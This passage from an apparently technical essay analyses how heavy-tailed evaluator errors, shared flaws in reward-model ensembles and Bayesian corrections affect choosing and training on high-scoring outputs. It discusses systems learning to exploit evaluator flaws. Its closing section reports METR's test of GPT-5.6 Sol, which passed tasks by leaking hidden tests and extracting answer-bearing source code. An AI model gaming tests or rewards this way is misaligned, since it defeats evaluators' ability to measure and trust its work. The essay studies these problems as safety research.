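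Milgrom also proved a version for ranges of signals. It implies that when errors are log-concave, raising the threshold never lowers the average true value of the outputs that pass.

So with log-concave errors, a developer who keeps the best of 1,000 outputs gains nothing from the correction when choosing among them, but it still helps with other decisions. If V and X are both standard normal, an output that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, so the developer should prefer an older output known to be worth 2. The correction can also reorder outputs if some evaluators are less precise than others. A score of 6 from an evaluator whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 implies an expected true value of only 0.6. Vaeth (2025) shows that the greater discount for less precise signals holds for any symmetric, log-concave prior and a wide class of symmetric errors, under a suitable definition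 of precision.

Milgrom's theorem also includes the converse, that if the errors are not log-concave, a higher score is worse news under some prior. In his example, an employee's effort V is between 0 and 0.9, luck X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and profit is their sum. A profit of 0.9 means the greatest possible effort and bad luck, while a profit of 1.0 means no effort and good luck. An employer who wants to reward effort could sensibly pay less for the higher profit.

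Chambers and Healy (2011), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*, showed that for any prior with a bounded range and more than one possible value, some error distribution makes a higher score worse news than a lower one. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, extended this result to thresholds.

In one of Heinsalu's constructions, the true value V is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The error is exactly 2 with probability one third, and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Outputs that score at least 1 have a mean true value of 0.58. Outputs that score at least 2 have a mean of 0.50, the same as the whole batch, because every output with an error of 2 passes and practically no others do. The errors never exceed 2, so a reversal can occur without a heavy tail if a group of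 large errors outnumbers the good outputs at high scores.

### Occasional large errors

A small change to the normal model is enough to produce such a group. Suppose V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of outputs and 10 for the other 1%. This has the same structure as the model of misconfigured web page tests. Let w be the posterior probability that an output has the larger kind of error. The corrected score is then an average of the answers from two normal models:

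m(u) = (1 − w) u/2 + w u/101

Bayes' theorem gives the odds on the larger error as

w / (1 − w) = 0.0014 × e^(0.245u²)

| Score u | Chance of the larger error | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.48 |
| 4.3 | 12% | 1.90 |
| 5 | 39% | 1.53 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0.08 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 0.20 |

Up to a score of about 3, the rare large errors hardly matter. The expected true value peaks at a score near 4.3 and then falls sharply, because a score of 6 is extremely unlikely for an output with an ordinary error but not unusual for one with a large error.

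The developer's best choice is therefore an output with a score close to 4.3, even if others score much higher. Among 1,000 outputs, the highest score is typically about 15, but the true value of the output with that score averages only about 0.24. If the developer instead picks the output with the highest corrected score, its true value averages about 1.9. Without large errors, the best of 1,000 would average 2.3, so the correction recovers most of the value lost to them.

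After reaching a minimum of about 0.08, the expected true value rises again, and for high scores it is approximately u/101. A mixture of two normal distributions is light-tailed, however wide one of them is, so Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues applies, and the mean true value goes to infinity as the threshold rises. But the expected true value does not return to 1.90 until the raw score is about 192, and fewer than one output in 10⁸⁰ scores that high, so no developer will ever see one. In practice these errors behave like heavy-tailed ones, and a developer who checked only whether they were light-tailed in the limit would choose the wrong output nearly every time.

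The corrected score can become unreliable if the developer uses it for training. Among the original system's outputs that score 4.3, 88% have ordinary errors, but training can change that proportion. The system could learn to exploit a flaw in the evaluator that reliably adds 4 points to a worthless answer, and produce that answer more and more often. The formula would still correct a score of 4.3 to 1.90, because it uses the old proportions. Choosing among a fixed batch of outputs does not have this problem.

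### Averages and medians of several evaluators

Developers often combine scores from several evaluators, hoping the errors will cancel. Averaging works very well when the errors are independent and normal, but it reduces extreme errors much less when they are heavy-tailed.

Suppose n evaluators have independent Student t errors with d degrees of freedom. For the average error to exceed a large y, the total must exceed ny, and with subexponential errors this almost always happens because a single error exceeds ny. There are n candidates for that single error, so

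Pr(average > y) ≈ n Pr(X > ny) ≈ n^(1−d) Pr(X > y)

Averaging n evaluators divides the chance of an error above a large value y by n^(d−1), but that chance still falls like y^(−d) as y grows. With d = 3, one evaluator has an error above 10 about once in 940 outputs, and the average of five has one about once in 22,000. With d = 1, the Cauchy case, averaging makes no difference.

A median protects better, because the median of five errors exceeds y only if at least three of them do. For large y, the probability of this is about 10 Pr(X > y)³. With d = 3, that probability falls like y^(−9), and the median error exceeds 10 about once in 83 million outputs. Even for Cauchy errors, the chance of exceeding 10 falls from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 3,300.

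A full Bayesian combination multiplies the error densities for all the ratings by the prior. Suppose three evaluators have independent errors of the two-variance kind and rate an output 1, 2 and 12. The average rating is 5 and the median is 2. If we assumed that every error had a standard deviation of 1, the expected true value would be 3.75. In the two-variance model it is 1.04, compared with 1.00 without the third rating. The median doesn't depend on how far away the 12 is, but including that rating still moves it from 1.5 to 2. The Bayesian calculation almost ignores the third rating, but would take it into account if it were 3. Unlike the median, however, the Bayesian calculation requires a model of the errors.

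### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume that the evaluators' errors are independent. Reward models often learn from similar data and start from similar language models, so they may share a flaw. If every evaluator overrates confident answers by the same amount, so do their average and median. The evaluators then count as closer to one source than to several, as do measurements that share one unknown variance.

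For errors of equal variance, the average correlation ρ between evaluators shows how much is left after averaging. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe J evaluators as equivalent to

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten evaluators are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

A developer who looks for disagreement among the evaluators can detect errors that only some of them make, but Afrin and Shihab prove that this cannot reveal an error they all share. If the true value of an output were higher by any amount and every evaluator's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two cases.

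A developer therefore needs some outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct. But if that measure is noisy and underrates an output, every evaluator appears to have overrated that output, so the noise looks exactly like a flaw the evaluators share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures with independent errors. The developer estimates the evaluators' errors once with each measure, then looks at how the two sets of estimates vary together. Noise that affects only one set averages out of this comparison.

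Afrin and Shihab also limit how much a search can exploit the remaining errors. If the combined error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance s², the score of the output chosen from K outputs overstates its true value by at most s√(2 log K) on average, leaving aside any constant bias. That is 3.7s for 1,000 outputs and 5.3s for a million. For Student t errors with d = 3, by contrast, searching 1,000 times as many outputs makes the largest error about ten times as large. The bound covers the two-variance errors only with s = 10, although their overall standard deviation is 1.4. Estimating s² from the variance of errors on ordinary outputs would therefore make the bound look far tighter than it is, and Afrin and Shihab warn that the variance alone does not justify the bound.

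Experiments with ensembles of reward models are consistent with this. According to Afrin and Shihab, earlier studies found that ensembles often reduce overoptimization, especially if their members differ before they learn from human preferences. The same studies found that every member shared some mistakes, which optimization could still exploit.

Shared mistakes also limit ensembles in other fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 language models on legal questions. Among the models that got a question wrong, on average 87% chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

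Averaging numerical forecasts can run into the same limit. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined a combination of 28 models that forecast COVID-19 in the United States. Its average error was 0.66 times that of a simple baseline, hardly better than the best single model's 0.67. If the models had been equally good, with independent and unbiased errors, averaging would have reduced the typical error by a factor of about five, the square root of 28. (*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* gives a more dramatic figure, an error of 0.03, apparently by dividing by 28 instead.)

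### Reward models that represent uncertainty

A reward model normally gives each output a single number. A Bayesian one gives a distribution of possible rewards, and the developer has to decide how to use it. If V replaces the reward in the usual KL-penalized objective, only the expected value of V matters for each output, so the developer should use that expected value, the corrected score, as the reward.

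Another calculation that also goes by the name Bayesian gives a different answer. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) considers a common way of treating training as a problem of inference, in which an output with reward r counts as optimal with a probability proportional to e^(r/β). Here β is the weight on the KL penalty. Averaging this probability over the possible rewards gives an effective reward that is higher than the expected reward whenever the reward is uncertain. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the effective reward is

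μ + s²/(2β)

With β = ½, an output gets a bonus of 1 if the standard deviation of its reward is 1, and a bonus of 0.01 if the standard deviation is 0.1. The same term made training favour the unreliable outputs in the earlier example with two kinds of output, although there it arose by accident from noisy scores and here it is part of the objective. For a heavy-tailed reward with no upper limit, the bonus would be infinite. A developer worried about reward hacking would want to penalise uncertainty instead, as some existing methods do.

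A Bayesian approach can also help earlier, when the reward model learns which features of an answer matter. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, calculate the reward as a weighted sum of non-negative factors that describe the answer, using the same weights for all answers. The prior favours factors and weights close to zero, so a feature such as length should count only if the human judgements consistently support it.

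Duan and colleagues tested how often their model agreed with human choices between two answers it had not seen in training. They compared it with an ordinary reward model and an ensemble, starting from two small Google language models.

| Starting model | Training comparisons | Ordinary | Ensemble | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 72.1% | 72.8% | 77.0% |
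| Gemma 2 2B | 40,000 | 74.5% | 75.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 400,000 | 76.6% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The ensemble gained at most about one point, while the Bayesian model gained two to five. The Bayesian model's lead over the best other method Duan and colleagues tried was smaller, and it disappeared with the better starting model and more data.

The results on length are more relevant to reward hacking. On a test set where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for the ordinary reward model and 0.12 for the Bayesian one. Duan and colleagues also used their reward model to train a larger language model, then asked two experts to compare its answers with its answers from before the training. The experts preferred the new answers 51% of the time and the old ones 31%, and called the rest ties. They judged only 50 pairs,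 and the comparison does not show whether training with an ordinary reward model would have done as well.

None of this makes the model reject outliers in Dawid's sense. Like most reward models, it assumes that people prefer the first of two answers with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. If someone chooses the much worse answer by mistake, the logarithm of this probability falls in proportion to the difference in rewards. That is how a double exponential density behaves, so a mistaken choice has bounded influence but never loses it. One could allow rejection by supposing that a small fraction of choices, say 1%, are random. No choice would then have a probability below 0.5%, and the model could dismiss a choice that conflicted badly with the others. This would protect the reward model from careless judgements during its own training. It would not give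 the finished model's errors a lighter tail.

### Choosing tails by imagining a conflict

The corrected score depends on g and f, both of which the developer has to choose. O'Hagan and Pericchi recommend thinking about conflicts before they occur. The developer asks which source they would believe if two of them disagreed badly, and gives the other source the heavier tail, instead of asking how many degrees of freedom an error distribution should have.

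Suppose first that a score conflicts with the system's track record because it is far higher than the score of any earlier output. If the score comes from a program that checks mathematical proofs, most people would believe it, so the prior for V should have the heavier tail. If it comes from a reward model that judges how helpful an essay is, they would probably suspect the reward model, so X should have the heavier tail.

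Asking whether a developer would believe one source over a group of others can put numbers on credences, because the credences of independent sources add up. Suppose the developer would believe a careful human reviewer over two reward models that agree with each other, but would believe three agreeing reward models over the reviewer. The reviewer's credence should then be between two and three times that of a reward model. If the reward models have Student t errors with d = 2, each has a credence of 3, so the reviewer's credence is between 6 and 9, which corresponds to a d between 5 and 8 for the reviewer.

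Since credences describe only very large conflicts, the developer also has to ask how high a score would have to be before a slightly lower one would be more reassuring. In the two-variance model that score is the peak, at 4.3, and the developer can adjust the proportion of large errors until the peak falls at a believable score. The developer should settle the answers before seeing any scores, as with the weight on historical data in a clinical trial.

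### Can anyone know the tail?

The obvious objection is that these imagined conflicts are guesses that ordinary data cannot correct. For example, the log-Pareto-tailed normal that Gagnon and Desgagné used would fit a thousand unremarkable measurements as well as the normal does. As Demski pointed out, random checks of outputs rarely include scores as extreme as those that selection reaches.

The objection is correct about random checks, but it applies just as much to assuming normal errors. A developer who ranks outputs by their raw scores is also making a very strong assumption about the tail. Since the developer has to guess either way, it makes sense to compare the consequences of each wrong guess.

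Suppose the developer allows for the 1% of large errors when there are none. Picking the highest corrected score out of 1,000 then gives an average true value of about 2.1, instead of the 2.3 from picking the highest raw score. If the large errors do exist and the developer ignores them, the average is 0.24 instead of 1.9. The first mistake lowers the average by 0.2 and the second by about 1.6, so allowing for large errors gives a higher expected true value if the chance that they exist is more than about one in nine.

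The details of the guess also have little effect on the peak. Making the large errors either ten times rarer or ten times larger moves it from 4.3 to 5.1. The density of the ordinary scores falls so quickly in this region that a tenfold change in the alternative shifts the crossing point only slightly. The shift would be larger if the ordinary errors already had a fairly heavy tail.

Developers can also collect data from the part of the tail they care about. In the two-variance example, ten random outputs have only a 10% chance of including one with a large error. But if developers score 10,000 outputs and have people examine the ten with the highest scores, practically all ten will have large errors, and the reviewers will see that the work is ordinary despite scores above 12.

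This works for selection from a batch, because the developer can sample the same range of scores that the selection will reach. It works less well for training, which can lead to outputs the original system would almost never have produced, so the developer would have to repeat the review as the system changes.

### Suspect results in a test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the evaluation organization METR published a test whose outcome depended almost entirely on how suspect results were handled. METR estimates an AI system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the system completes half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The test set has more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

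OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often found ways to pass a task without solving it. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) counted these exploits as cheating and detected them more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

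| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The parallel with outlier rejection is only an analogy. METR did not specify a prior or an error distribution, and none of the three figures is a posterior mean. METR also identified specific exploits rather than inferring the cheating from surprisingly good results, and an exploit is much better evidence about the error than a high score.

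Still, counting the runs as successes resembles taking the score at face value, and discarding them resembles rejecting an outlier. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as failures gives a narrower interval, but it assumes that GPT-5.6 Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly.

METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading systems, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test results that OpenAI had shared. This evidence served much like a prior.

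A proper model would need to include the reasons for the cheating. If GPT-5.6 Sol cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve, a cheating run is evidence of a failure, and discarding it makes the time horizon look too long. If it cheats whenever cheating is easier, it may well have been able to solve many of those tasks, and counting them as failures makes the time horizon look too short. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Running the same tasks again with clearer instructions and the known exploits removed would help show which explanation is right.
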